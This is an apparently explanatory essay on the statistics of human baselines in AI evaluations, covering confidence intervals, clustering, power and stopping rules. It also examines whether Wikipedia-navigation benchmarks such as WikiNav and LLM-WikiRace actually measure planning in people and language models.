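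In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A five-hour horizon would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half hours. The horizons' doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, probably because the correction raises the horizons of older and newer models by similar proportions. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

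Another error works in the opposite direction. When nobody has completed a task, a METR researcher estimates its length. In the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR's March analysis found that about 80% of the researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so some estimates could be very wrong. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to include many that are really shorter, which makes the best models' time horizons look too long. Correcting for this might lower them by around 30%, though METR considered anything from no change to a 60% reduction possible. This effect is about as large as that of counting failed attempts, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out for any particular model.

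## How much a handful of people can show

Nogueira and Cho would have got somewhat different scores with five other volunteers or another sample of queries. They published no margins of error, so we estimate from their percentages how much the scores might have varied. Figures below without a named source are our own calculations.

### Recovering the counts

A small number of trials can produce only certain percentages. Twenty trials can give 5% or 10% but never 7%. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who look for errors in published psychology, used this fact to create the GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which checks whether a reported average is possible for the stated number of participants. For percentages reported to one decimal place, the test can rule out values only if there were fewer than 1,000 trials, because with 1,000 or more every such percentage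 is possible.

Running the test backwards on the WikiNav scores gives the minimum of 109 trials. This suggested that each of the five volunteers had up to 20 queries at every hop limit, for a total of up to 100 per limit. The table lists every count up to 100 that fits the published scores.

| Hop limit | Published score (%) | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.5 | 8 of 55, 9 of 62, 10 of 69, 11 of 76, 12 of 83 |
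| 8 | 8.8 | 3 of 34, 5 of 57, 6 of 68, 7 of 80, 8 of 91 |
| 16 | 5.0 | 1 of 20, 2 of 40, 3 of 60, 4 of 80, 5 of 100 |

No number of trials appears in all three rows, so the volunteers can't have seen the same number of queries at every hop limit.

These counts hold only if Nogueira and Cho pooled the trials. Suppose instead that four volunteers solved 12 of 80 queries between them and the fifth solved 1 of 8 before stopping. The average of their five success rates is exactly 14.5%, while the pooled rate is 14.8%.

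### Margins of error

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true success rate in about 95% of repeated trials. For successes and failures, the *exact binomial interval* excludes any true rate that would make the observed result very surprising. If the volunteers solved 1 query of 20, the interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. At the upper end, the chance of one success or none would be only 2.5%, and at the lower end, the chance of one success or more would be 2.5%.

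The table gives this interval for the smallest and largest possible counts at each hop limit, with the agents' scores for comparison.

| Hop limit | Volunteers' count | Exact 95% interval (%) | Small recurrent agent (%) | Best agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 of 55 | 6.5 to 27 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 12 of 83 | 7.7 to 24 | 44.8 | 46.8 |
| 8 | 3 of 34 | 1.9 to 24 | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| 8 | 8 of 91 | 3.9 to 17 | 13.3 | 34.2 |
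| 16 | 1 of 20 | 0.1 to 25 | 3.6 | 28.2 |
| 16 | 5 of 100 | 1.6 to 11 | 3.6 | 28.2 |

The best agent's score is above the interval in every row. If people could solve 28.2% of the queries at hop limit 16, they would have a 1.2% chance of solving at most one of 20, and a far smaller chance of solving only five of 100.

The small agent clearly beat the volunteers at hop limit 4, but its scores at hop limits 8 and 16 lie inside the volunteers' intervals. The volunteers' deficit at 8 and their lead at 16 could easily be luck. At hop limit 16, people no better than the small agent would still solve at least five queries out of 100 about 29% of the time, and at least one out of 20 about 52% of the time.

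Many researchers use a simpler formula for the interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of trials. It relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For 1 success in 20, it gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. The lower end is impossible and the upper end is far too low. For no successes in 20, it gives an interval of zero width, which would mean it was certain that nobody could ever succeed. The exact interval for that result extends to 17%, so a short pilot in which everyone fails doesn't show that people can't do the task.

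Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the simple formula on simulated evaluations of language models. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They consider the exact interval somewhat too wide and recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval is 0.9% to 24% for 1 success in 20 and 2.2% to 11% for 5 in 100, so the conclusions about WikiNav stay the same.

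### Trials by the same person

These intervals treat every trial as independent. But a volunteer who navigates well will tend to do well on all 20 queries, and one who is bored will do badly on most of them. We therefore learn less about people in general from a second trial by the same person than from a first trial by someone new.

Statisticians call such data *clustered*. Medical researchers face the same problem when they study many patients from each of a few practices. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that if all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would add nothing.

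*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives a simple formula for the loss, called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of trials per person and r is the correlation between two trials by the same person. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With 20 trials per person and r = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 100 trials are as informative as about 34 independent ones.

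The table shows how r affects the interval around a score of 5% from five people with 20 trials each. The intervals use Wilson's method with the reduced number of trials.

| Correlation (r) | Design effect | Independent trials that 100 are worth | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 2.2 to 11 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 34 | 1.3 to 18 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 21 | 0.9 to 23 |
| 0.28 | 6.3 | 16 | 0.7 to 27 |

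Nobody knows the value of r for WikiNav. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.2. However, its clusters are groups of students, and two trials by one person may be more alike than two students in one group. The last row of the table is based on the experiment with hired Wikipedia players. Their results across eight games had a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency) of 0.76, which implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between any two games.

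I expect r to be lower at hop limit 16, because people's success rates have less room to differ when hardly anyone succeeds. With an average success rate of 5%, even r = 0.1 means that people's true success rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Most people would then solve almost none of the queries, and a few would solve well over a tenth of them.

The best agent's 28.2% is outside the interval in every row, though only just in the last. A rough check is also possible without a value for r. Suppose each volunteer tried 20 queries at hop limit 16 and the group solved five in total. Even if one volunteer solved all five, that person scored 25%, so every volunteer scored below the best agent. If half of all people would beat the agent on such a set, the chance of picking five who all score below it is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

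### Why five people can't show how much people differ

A researcher who has the individual results could try to estimate the effect of clustering from them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this for language-model tests in which several questions share a passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the *clustered standard error*, which accounts for similarity among questions about the same passage, was about three times the ordinary one. The test was therefore only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

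The method works well with 588 passages but breaks down with five people. For people with m trials each and n trials in total, the clustered standard error is

√(Σ(s − m × p)²) / n

where s is one person's number of successes, p is the overall success rate, and the sum runs over the people. Suppose five people solve five queries out of 100. If each person solves one, everybody matches the average exactly and the formula gives an error of zero. If one person solves all five, it gives 4.5 percentage points. The ordinary standard error is 2.2 points in both cases. A little luck in who solves which query can therefore make the same 5% look perfectly precise or very uncertain.

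Even when individual scores follow a bell curve, five people reveal little about its width. The true standard deviation could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. With 63 people, the range narrows to 0.85 to 1.2 times.

Corrections for small numbers of clusters can't replace the information that more clusters would provide. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied one to a study with 22 clusters because simulations suggest correcting when there are fewer than 30. The correction raised the p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) from 0.0002 to 0.0018.

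This correction, the *wild cluster bootstrap*, simulates results with no true effect by randomly keeping or reversing the sign of each cluster's deviations. It then counts how often the simulated effect is at least as large as the observed one. With five people, each treated as a cluster, there are only 32 patterns of signs. Two of them, all kept and all reversed, reproduce the size of the observed effect, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. The result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05 however far the agent was ahead.

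Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals when there was little data. They prefer Bayesian models, which combine the data with an explicit assumption about how much the clusters differ. With five volunteers, the result would depend heavily on that assumption. Basing the assumption on a larger study, such as the one with 397 hired players, would help, as would reporting how the result changes under other assumptions.

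### Queries differ too

Some queries are much harder than others, so a baseline also depends on which ones people receive. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran AI agents repeatedly on the same questions. On GAIA, a set of tasks for AI agents, differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation in results, depending on the model. The rest came from the same agent getting different results on repeated attempts at the same question.

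If P people all try the same Q queries, the variance of their average score is approximately

p(1 − p) × [a/P + b/Q + (1 − a − b)/(P × Q)]

where a is the share of the variation due to differences between people and b the share due to differences between queries. Take five people, 20 queries and a = 0.1, and suppose b = 0.3, the bottom of the range for GAIA. The 100 trials are then worth about 24 independent ones. If every volunteer received a different set of 20 queries, they would be worth 34. Nogueira and Cho don't say whether the volunteers all saw the same queries.

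Giving each volunteer different queries is better for estimating an average score, but volunteers are easier to compare when they all answer the same ones. Otherwise, one person may score higher because they were given easier queries.

A *mixed-effects model* handles both kinds of variation at once. It might describe each trial as

log(chance of success / chance of failure) = overall level + person's skill − query's difficulty

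The model assumes that skills and difficulties each follow a bell curve, and it estimates the width of each. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) compares such models with plain averages for testing language models, and points out that the models also show how hard each question is and where the variation comes from.

Another method is to *bootstrap* over people and queries. The researcher draws five people at random from the original five, allowing repeats, does the same with the queries, and recalculates the score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score depends on which people and queries were sampled. But any given person is missing from 33% of these draws. If one volunteer solved all the queries that anyone solved, a third of the simulated groups would score zero, more because the group is small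 than because people are bad at the task.

A researcher has to account for how much people differ when claiming that people in general do worse than the agent, but not when claiming only that these five volunteers did. NIST, the American standards agency that published the work by Keller and colleagues, draws the same distinction for questions, separating accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from "generalized" accuracy.

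### Comparing results query by query

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so taking the difference on each question removes some of the noise. This would help with the two WikiNav agents at hop limit 4, where the test set has only 1,000 queries. The best agent led the small one by 2.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.4 points if we treat their results as unrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the margin to 3.1 points, which is still too wide to establish which agent was better.

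The same advice would not help much in comparing the volunteers with the best agent at hop limit 16. The agent's score there comes from 20,000 queries, so it is accurate to within about 0.6 points. Using only its results on the 100 or fewer queries that people saw would lose that precision and make the comparison less accurate, however well the two sets of results matched.

The agent's results on those queries are still worth checking. If it solved only 15% of them, the volunteers probably got an unusually hard set.

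### How many people, and how many queries each

*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect a real difference. A researcher can calculate it before recruiting anyone. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends doing this for every human evaluation in language research, and suggests that the calculation will usually call for more people and items than is customary.

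Suppose an agent's success rate p₀ is known almost exactly and people's true rate is p₁. The number of independent human trials needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It takes about 1,500 independent trials to distinguish a human rate of 5.0% from the small agent's 3.6%, but only about 21 to distinguish it from the best agent's 28.2%, which is why even the WikiNav trial could detect the larger difference.

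The required number of trials also depends on the significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of giving people access to AI. A human baseline is a different kind of study, but the same threshold would raise the 1,500 trials to about 2,500. In Miller's own example, detecting a difference of three percentage points between two models takes 969 questions under plausible assumptions, so Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

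Five people could never provide the equivalent of 1,500 independent trials. As each person completes more trials, the equivalent number of independent trials approaches the number of people divided by r. For five people and r = 0.1, that limit is 50.

The next table shows what it would take to distinguish 5.0% from 3.6% with r = 0.1. The hours are based on an assumed six minutes per query, which matches the WikiNav trial if its two hours covered 20 queries.

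| Queries per person | People needed | Total trials | Hours of navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 5 | 430 | 2,150 | 215 |
| 20 | 220 | 4,450 | 445 |
| 100 | 170 | 16,700 | 1,670 |

Adding people is far more efficient than adding queries, but each new person also has to be recruited, instructed and given a warm-up. If this takes C minutes per person and each query takes c minutes, the cheapest number of queries per person is

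m = √((C/c) × (1 − r)/r)

With half an hour of preparation, six minutes per query and r = 0.1, this comes to about seven queries per person. With r = 0.28, it is between three and four. Nogueira and Cho asked for up to 20. At r = 0.1, twenty people answering five queries each would have given them the equivalent of 71 independent trials, about twice as many as five people answering 20 each.

Giving each person more queries helps when the researcher wants to know about individuals. A volunteer who solves 5 of 20 queries scores 25%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%. That is too wide to tell whether the volunteer is an expert or just did unusually well that day.

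If the number of people is fixed, the researcher can calculate the smallest difference the trial is likely to detect. With 100 independent trials, people would need a true success rate of nearly 10% to have a good chance of showing that they beat the small agent, and with the equivalent of 34, they would need about 15%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI tests that includes the smallest detectable difference, the reasons for the sample size and any dependence between results. The arithmetic is now fairly easy. *evalci* (2026) describes a free program that calculates intervals and significance tests, but the program needs a table with the result on each item and can't work from three percentages alone.

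### When to stop recruiting

Some researchers recruit participants until the results seem to stabilize. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) did this for a human baseline unrelated to navigation. It tested *persona agents*, language models that play a person with a given background, by asking them chains of questions and checking the answers for contradictions. For comparison, 63 people answered questions about their own lives under the same procedure.

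The participants arrived in five waves, bringing the total to 20, 30, 41, 53 and finally 63. Kim and colleagues recalculated the averages after each wave. The score for not contradicting oneself or dodging questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 after the first wave and 0.90 after every later one. The other two scores moved by no more than 0.02. None of the changes was statistically significant, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the baseline was stable and stopped adding participants.

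Reporting the averages at every stage is good practice, and few studies do it. But the significance tests were very unlikely to detect a change. Each test compared the whole pool with the pool one wave earlier, using a method meant for two separate groups, even though 53 of the 63 people at the last step were in both pools. The ten newcomers would have had to average about 0.12 below the other 53, more than two standard deviations, to produce a significant result on the first score. A direct comparison of the ten with the 53 would have detected a difference of about 0.035.

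The last wave may have been different. The average score for how often people gave the same answer when asked the same question again fell from 0.95 to 0.94 after the last ten people joined. The published p-value of 0.58 implies that these ten averaged roughly 0.05 lower than the people before them. The difference was not statistically significant, even though it was about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

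A running average also becomes steadier as the pool grows, whoever joins, because each new participant counts for less. Researchers who stop recruiting once it looks steady are more likely to stop when chance variations happen to cancel out. A steady average can still be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. Kim and colleagues used *snowball sampling*, in which participants recruit people they know, and ended up with mostly Korean participants in their twenties to forties. They acknowledge that this limits how representative the baseline is. Recruiting more people the same way would have made the average steadier without making the sample more representative.

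The first wave of people was enough for the main comparison. The best group of persona agents scored 0.81 on the first measure, against 0.90 for people, but each group contained only ten personas, whose scores varied widely. Nearly all the uncertainty about the gap came from those ten. The 43 extra people, at $30 each, reduced the standard error of the difference by about 3%. Testing more personas would have been a better use of the money. WikiNav had the opposite imbalance, with thousands of queries for the agents and a handful of people.

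A better rule is to choose the width of the interval in advance and recruit until the interval is that narrow. To estimate a success rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, for example, a researcher needs around 460 independent trials. With r = 0.1 and seven queries per person, that means just over 100 people.

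## What a comparison of scores shows about planning

In February 2016, Nogueira and Cho used a human success rate to argue that their agents were worse than people at planning. Planning here means choosing a move for where it leads several steps later, and changing course when the plan fails. A success rate doesn't show how anyone found the target, and more volunteers would only make the rate more precise.

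### The argument of February 2016

Nogueira and Cho based this conclusion on two premises: the volunteers' deficit shrank as the targets got further away, and longer searches demand more planning. The conclusion follows only if nothing else about a long search is harder for agents than for people.

They also used "planning" loosely, to mean "sequential decision making". Their example is a query about an epic that Antoine Galland translated in the 18th century. A navigator can pursue literature first and history second, or the other way round, and the better order gives a shorter route. But an agent that always takes the link closest to the query might go from literature to the history of literature without considering the order.

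The shrinking gap may be due to chance. In the May table, the small recurrent agent scored 3.1 times as high as the volunteers at hop limit 4, 1.5 times as high at 8, and 0.7 times as high at 16. Ratios are a better guide than percentage points here, because any gap in points has to shrink as both scores approach zero. Chance would rarely produce so large a change in the ratio if the volunteers attempted the largest number of queries that fits their published scores, but it easily could if they attempted the smallest.

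Suppose the change is real. A simple formula can reproduce it without any reference to planning:

success rate = q × p^d

Here d is the distance to the target, p is the chance of staying on a workable route at each hop, and q covers everything that doesn't depend on distance, such as recognizing the target. The small agent's scores at two and eight hops imply a p of about 0.66 and a q of about 1, while the volunteers' scores imply about 0.84 and 0.21. At four hops, the formula predicts 19% for the agent, which scored 13.3%, and 10% for the volunteers, who scored 8.8%.

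On this reading, the volunteers failed about four queries in five for reasons unrelated to distance, perhaps by overlooking the query sentence on the right page. They stayed on course better than the agent, so their disadvantage mattered less on long searches. The agent's score fell with distance simply because a longer route gave it more chances to go wrong.

People could stay on course more often without planning better. They know more about the world, so they are less likely to confuse a military exercise with physical exercise. They can also remember a promising page and return to it, while the agent's beam search permanently drops routes. The agent may also stray more often because its training included only correct routes. Quitting can't explain the shrinking gap, because it would lower human scores most on the longest searches and so hide some of the volunteers' advantage there.

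The larger agent that Nogueira and Cho added in May beat the same volunteers even on the longest searches. It still scored links one step at a time, with no procedure for simulating later moves. A large recurrent network might learn to keep something like an intended route in its internal state, so we can't conclude that the agent didn't plan. But the weakness that Nogueira and Cho had attributed to poor planning disappeared without anyone adding a planning method.

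### Simple agents that beat people

Four years earlier, West and Leskovec (2012), in *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, tested whether navigating Wikipedia requires human-like reasoning. To get from Mozart to the film *The Terminator*, a person might reason that Mozart and Arnold Schwarzenegger both came from Austria. West and Leskovec built agents that lacked such background knowledge and had only a few numbers about each link.

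At each page, these agents score every linked page and move to the highest-scoring one they haven't visited. They take a link to the target whenever they see one, and go back a page when they have already visited every linked page. They are *greedy agents*, meaning they take the link that looks best now.

The scores depend on how many links a page has and how similar its text is to the target's. The agents measure similarity with *TF-IDF*, a method that compares the words on two pages and gives more weight to rare ones. They can also compare the two pages' outgoing links and their positions in Wikispeedia's tree of categories.

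Some agents followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the page with the most similar text. Others learned how much weight to give each number, with separate weights for each step of the route. They trained on links that shortened the distance to the target, or on links that people had clicked. One agent used reinforcement learning instead. It started with random weights and adjusted them as it played, receiving a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every other step.

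West and Leskovec compared the agents with people on 1,200 Wikispeedia puzzles, each with at least four human games. For each puzzle, they used the median length of those games.

| | People | Best agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a game, as a multiple of the shortest path | 2 | 1.5 |
| Games more than twice as long as the shortest path | 29% | 7% |
| Games finished within four clicks | 30% | 75% |

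An agent's performance depended on which numbers it used to choose the next page. An agent that always chose the page with the most links took about 20 times as many steps as necessary. But most of the other agents beat people on average, even though none could look beyond the next page. An agent can therefore outperform people on this task without planning.

The averages don't show that the agents occasionally got completely lost and had to search nearly the whole site, which people rarely did. With a limit of nine clicks or more, people would have finished a larger share of the games than the agents, even after correcting for abandoned games. West and Leskovec suggest, as a hypothesis for future research, that people make rough plans with backup options.

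When a page linked to the target, people also failed to take that link 17% of the time. West and Leskovec suspect that players skim for the links they expect to find and overlook the others. If so, planning sometimes lowers a player's score, because a navigator with no plan has to check every link.

The agents had one advantage over people in the comparison. They were given a similarity score based on the full text of each linked page, while people had to open a page to read it. West and Leskovec consider the difference minor because the agents received only the score, not the text. But the greedy programs that Hickey and colleagues tested won far fewer games when they had only the titles of the linked articles.

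Greedy agents also do worse on the full English Wikipedia than on Wikispeedia's small selection of articles. On the full Wikipedia, a greedy program that Hickey and colleagues built with TF-IDF won 47% of its games and their best greedy programs won 53%, while GPT-4o won 71%. In the games they won, these greedy programs took 33 to 36 more steps than necessary, and GPT-4o took about 22 extra.

One game, from "Magic star" (an arrangement of numbers in a star) to the choir of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle, shows what a greedy agent can miss. GPT-4o's second move was to "Religion", which a greedy program called E5-Small rated no closer to the target than the start page. GPT-4o then went through religious music and choirs and arrived in ten steps, while E5-Small took 41. Choosing "Religion" looks like planning, since the page was useful for where it led. But the simple TF-IDF program took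 only 12 steps, through Dublin Castle and an album of hymns. GPT-4o also overlooked a direct link to the target at its eighth step, as people sometimes do.

### How people choose their routes

The best evidence that people plan comes from the routes they take. Lan and Mattar, in *Characterizing Human Planning on Large, Real-World Conceptual Networks* (2025), analysed more than 75,000 Wikispeedia games, about 50,000 of which ended at the target. Players usually moved first to a well-connected page and, near the end, to pages closer to the target's topic. On the way from "Asteroid" to "Viking", many went through "Earth", "Europe" or "Norse mythology", even when a less obvious page offered a shorter route.

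To measure these preferences, Lan and Mattar gave each link a value:

U = β₀(1 − path distance) + β₁(1 − semantic distance) + β₂(number of links)

Path distance is the true number of hops from the linked page to the target, and semantic distance is how much their titles differ in meaning. In the model, players are more likely to click a link with a higher U. Lan and Mattar estimated the three weights from half of each player's choices and tested them on the other half. The version with all three terms best described about 78% of players. The number of links mattered more in the first half of a game, and similarity to the target mattered more in the second.

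They then simulated four ways of choosing a route:

- A greedy model takes the link that scores best on similarity and number of links.
- A breadth-first model searches ahead but has no sense of which pages look promising.
- A model based on A*, a standard search method, explores possible routes in order of their estimated total length.
- A hierarchical version of A* divides the site into clusters of closely linked pages, plans a sequence of clusters, and then finds a way through each one.

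Lan and Mattar imitated people's limits by giving the search models a map with 10% of its links wrong and sometimes cutting their searches short. They ran each model 30 times on 100 puzzles whose shortest path was three hops.

The hierarchical model reached the most targets within ten steps and searched the least per move. It was the only model whose success on a puzzle helped predict how well people did on it. Like people, it favoured hubs early and topics similar to the target's late, while ordinary A* moved towards the target's topic from the start. People took longer per step on routes through less obvious pages, and the hierarchical model searched more on those routes.

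This is good evidence that the hierarchical model resembles people more than the other three do. But an agent can take hubs-first routes without planning. When West and Leskovec trained a greedy agent on human clicks, it learned to favour pages with many links at the start and to avoid them after two clicks. Lan and Mattar's greedy model appears to have used the same scoring throughout, so they didn't test a greedy model whose scoring changes along the route.

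Lan and Mattar's choice model offers stronger evidence. People tended to choose links that were actually closer to the target, even after the model accounted for similarity and number of links. The greedy model showed almost no such tendency. Either looking ahead or background knowledge would explain the difference. A player who knows that Marie Curie was born in Poland can see a route from "Poland" to "Radium" that isn't apparent from the titles. I think people probably make rough plans on this task, though we can't tell from these data how far ahead they look.

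Hickey and colleagues found another difference between people and language models, in the number of extra steps beyond the shortest path. They fitted a *negative binomial distribution*, in which the chance of x extra steps is

Pr(x) = C(x + n − 1, x) × (1 − p)^x × p^n

Here C(x + n − 1, x) is the number of ways to arrange the mistakes among the correct steps. The formula describes a player who needs n correct steps, gets each one right with probability p, and makes no progress on a mistaken step. For the language models, n was about 1, as if each game depended on finding one crucial link. For people, n was about 3, or 4.5 when Hickey and colleagues allowed for long games that the time limit might have cut off.

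People and models therefore seem to play differently. But a larger n isn't a sign of planning, since the formula describes a player who never looks ahead. The models' low n may partly come from mixing easy and hard puzzles, which spreads out the number of extra steps and lowers the estimate of n.

### LLM-WikiRace and the "planning gap"

Ziomek and colleagues built LLM-WikiRace to test planning in language models. It has 200 easy, 150 medium and 100 hard games. The table gives success rates in percent from the June 2026 version, which doesn't cover models released since.

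| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.0 | 69.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 60.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.5 | 56.0 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5 | 39.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

With only 100 hard games, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1's score on them runs from 20% to 39%, so its lead over Gemini 3 may be luck. As in WikiNav, the steep drop in scores from easy to hard games doesn't establish a lack of planning, because longer routes give every navigator more chances to go wrong.

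Ziomek and colleagues went further than Nogueira and Cho by trying to measure knowledge separately. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of Wikipedia pages and asked whether the first page in each pair links directly to the second. The link existed in 200 pairs and ran only in the opposite direction in another 200. In the rest, the pages were two, three or four hops apart. They summarized the answers with an *F1 score*, which is high only if a model finds most of the real links and rarely reports false ones.

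Among models without special training in reasoning, those with better link knowledge generally won more games. Models trained to reason before answering won more often than expected for their link knowledge, by up to 20 percentage points. Ziomek and colleagues call this difference the "planning gap" and suggest that it reflects better planning. One reasoning model, GPT-5 mini, showed no gap.

This is a much better argument than the one from 2016, because it compares models with similar knowledge. But the test may measure the wrong knowledge. During a game, the model sees the links on its current page and has to guess what lies beyond them. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that recalling likely links differs from answering yes or no about a named pair of pages. Writing out its reasoning may help a model both recall such links and plan a route, so "planning gap" is only a plausible interpretation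 of the extra success.

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence of planning. In one game, Gemini 3 had to get from a small French commune to fibrin, a protein in blood clots. It chose "France" and listed possible routes from there through health care, medicine and blood. If this text reflects how the model made its choice, it was planning several moves ahead. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games by each of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that Gemini explicitly aimed for hubs in 72% of its games and Claude in 94%.

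A training experiment suggests that models can win many easy games without this kind of foresight. Ziomek and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to pick the link closest to the target in a single move. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games and from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, and stayed at zero on hard ones. The model may have learned to judge links better, but part of the gain may have come from learning to answer in the required format. In a separate test with slightly different link lists, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen won 49% of the easy games without this training.

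#### Loops and recovery

Ziomek and colleagues argue that the best models plan well but recover badly when a plan fails. They define a loop as any second visit to a page. Gemini 3 looped in 86% of its hard games and won only 10% of those, but it won every hard game without a loop. Across models, the success rate was about ten percentage points lower for a ten-point increase in the share of games with loops.

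Much of this relationship probably arises because a failed game usually lasts all 30 steps, which leaves far more time to revisit a page than a win in six steps. Looping may therefore be a result of failure rather than its cause. The definition also counts a deliberate return to a hub to try another link as a loop, though this is a sensible move for models that have no back button.

The share of looping games that a model wins is more informative than how often it loops. On medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi won 29% of those games and Llama won 17%. On easy games, Gemini 3 won 62% of the games in which it looped. For Claude Opus 4.5 on hard games, Ziomek and colleagues report this figure as 1% in one place and 12% in another, but only 12% is consistent with the model's overall score.

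Recovery still depends on knowledge, since a model that knows more about the topic has more alternatives to try. Nobody has calculated the same figure for people on these puzzles, so we don't know whether models recover worse than people do.

#### Help from the map

The software also does some of the navigation, because it trims long lists of links to the 50 closest to the target. The models aren't given the true distances, but when a list is trimmed, those distances determine which links they can choose from.

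This matters most on hubs, which have the most links. When a model goes to "France", the software removes many of the dead ends before showing it the list of links. Heading for a hub therefore works better in LLM-WikiRace than on the real site, and a model that always does so may seem better at planning than it is.

The trimming probably doesn't explain the overall ranking, since most models did about as well with a mostly random selection of links. Even so, a stricter test would show every link.

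### The same puzzles with and without visible links

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Wikipedia Graph Navigation* (2025), Margiotta, Croce and Basili gave language models 120 puzzles that people had already played on The Wiki Game. They chose the puzzles from a collection of about 4,000 and divided them into four groups of 30 by how often people had solved them.

The models played two main versions of the game. In the "blind" version, a model received only the start and target titles and had to write a complete route. In the "link-aware" version, it saw the links on each page and chose one at a time, as people do. The table gives success rates in percent for people and for GPT-4.1, the strongest model in the study.

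| Difficulty for people | People | GPT-4.1, blind | GPT-4.1, links visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 56.7 | 56.7 | 100 |
| Hard | 34.4 | 20.0 | 90 |
| Very hard | 14.8 | 3.3 | 90 |
| Impossible | 0 | 3.3 | 80 |

People did clearly better than GPT-4.1 did blind on the hard and very hard puzzles, so Margiotta and colleagues' description of its blind results as nearly indistinguishable from people's fits the medium puzzles but not the harder ones. Still, the model wrote out a remarkable number of working routes from memory.

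The blind version comes closest to a test of pure planning, because the model must choose the whole route before making a move. But it also requires the model to remember which links exist. On the first three groups, every one of GPT-4.1's failed routes included a nonexistent link between real Wikipedia pages. Some of these routes would have been sensible plans if the links had existed.

Seeing the links removes this problem, but it also removes the need to plan the whole route in advance. The large improvement therefore can't show how well GPT-4.1 plans. Asking it to explain each step of a blind route made little difference. The biggest change was on the very hard puzzles, where it solved four out of 30 instead of one.

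The comparison with people is also skewed on the "impossible" puzzles, where people score zero by design because Margiotta and colleagues sorted the puzzles by human success. A group of puzzles that GPT-4.1 had failed would make people look better in the same way. Using the same puzzles for both makes a comparison fairer only if nobody chose the puzzles because one side had failed them.

GPT-4.1 also took shorter routes than people. With visible links, its average winning route was 3.0 steps on medium puzzles and 4.0 on hard ones, compared with 5.5 and 6.6 for people. Hickey and colleagues found the opposite, using different models, puzzles and limits. Whether people or models are more efficient depends on such details, so efficiency, like success, is not a direct measure of planning.

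### Tests that separate planning from knowledge

*Constrained Wikigame* limits which categories of page the navigator may visit and requires the navigator to justify each move under that rule. It scores success, rule violations, route length and the validity of the reasoning. Scoring individual moves as well as the final result should help to distinguish a well-reasoned win from a lucky one. But the test is better suited to measuring deduction than planning, because a navigator can follow the rule one link at a time without looking ahead, and a valid justification may not be the real reason for a move.

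A stronger design would give every navigator the same knowledge. Researchers could invent a small website about a fictional country, so that neither people nor language models had read about it. Everyone would see a complete list of its pages and links throughout the game, so they would also have less to remember. Failures to find a short route would then be better evidence about planning. On a real site, researchers could give people the same link-knowledge test that Ziomek and colleagues gave models, then compare people and agents with similar scores.

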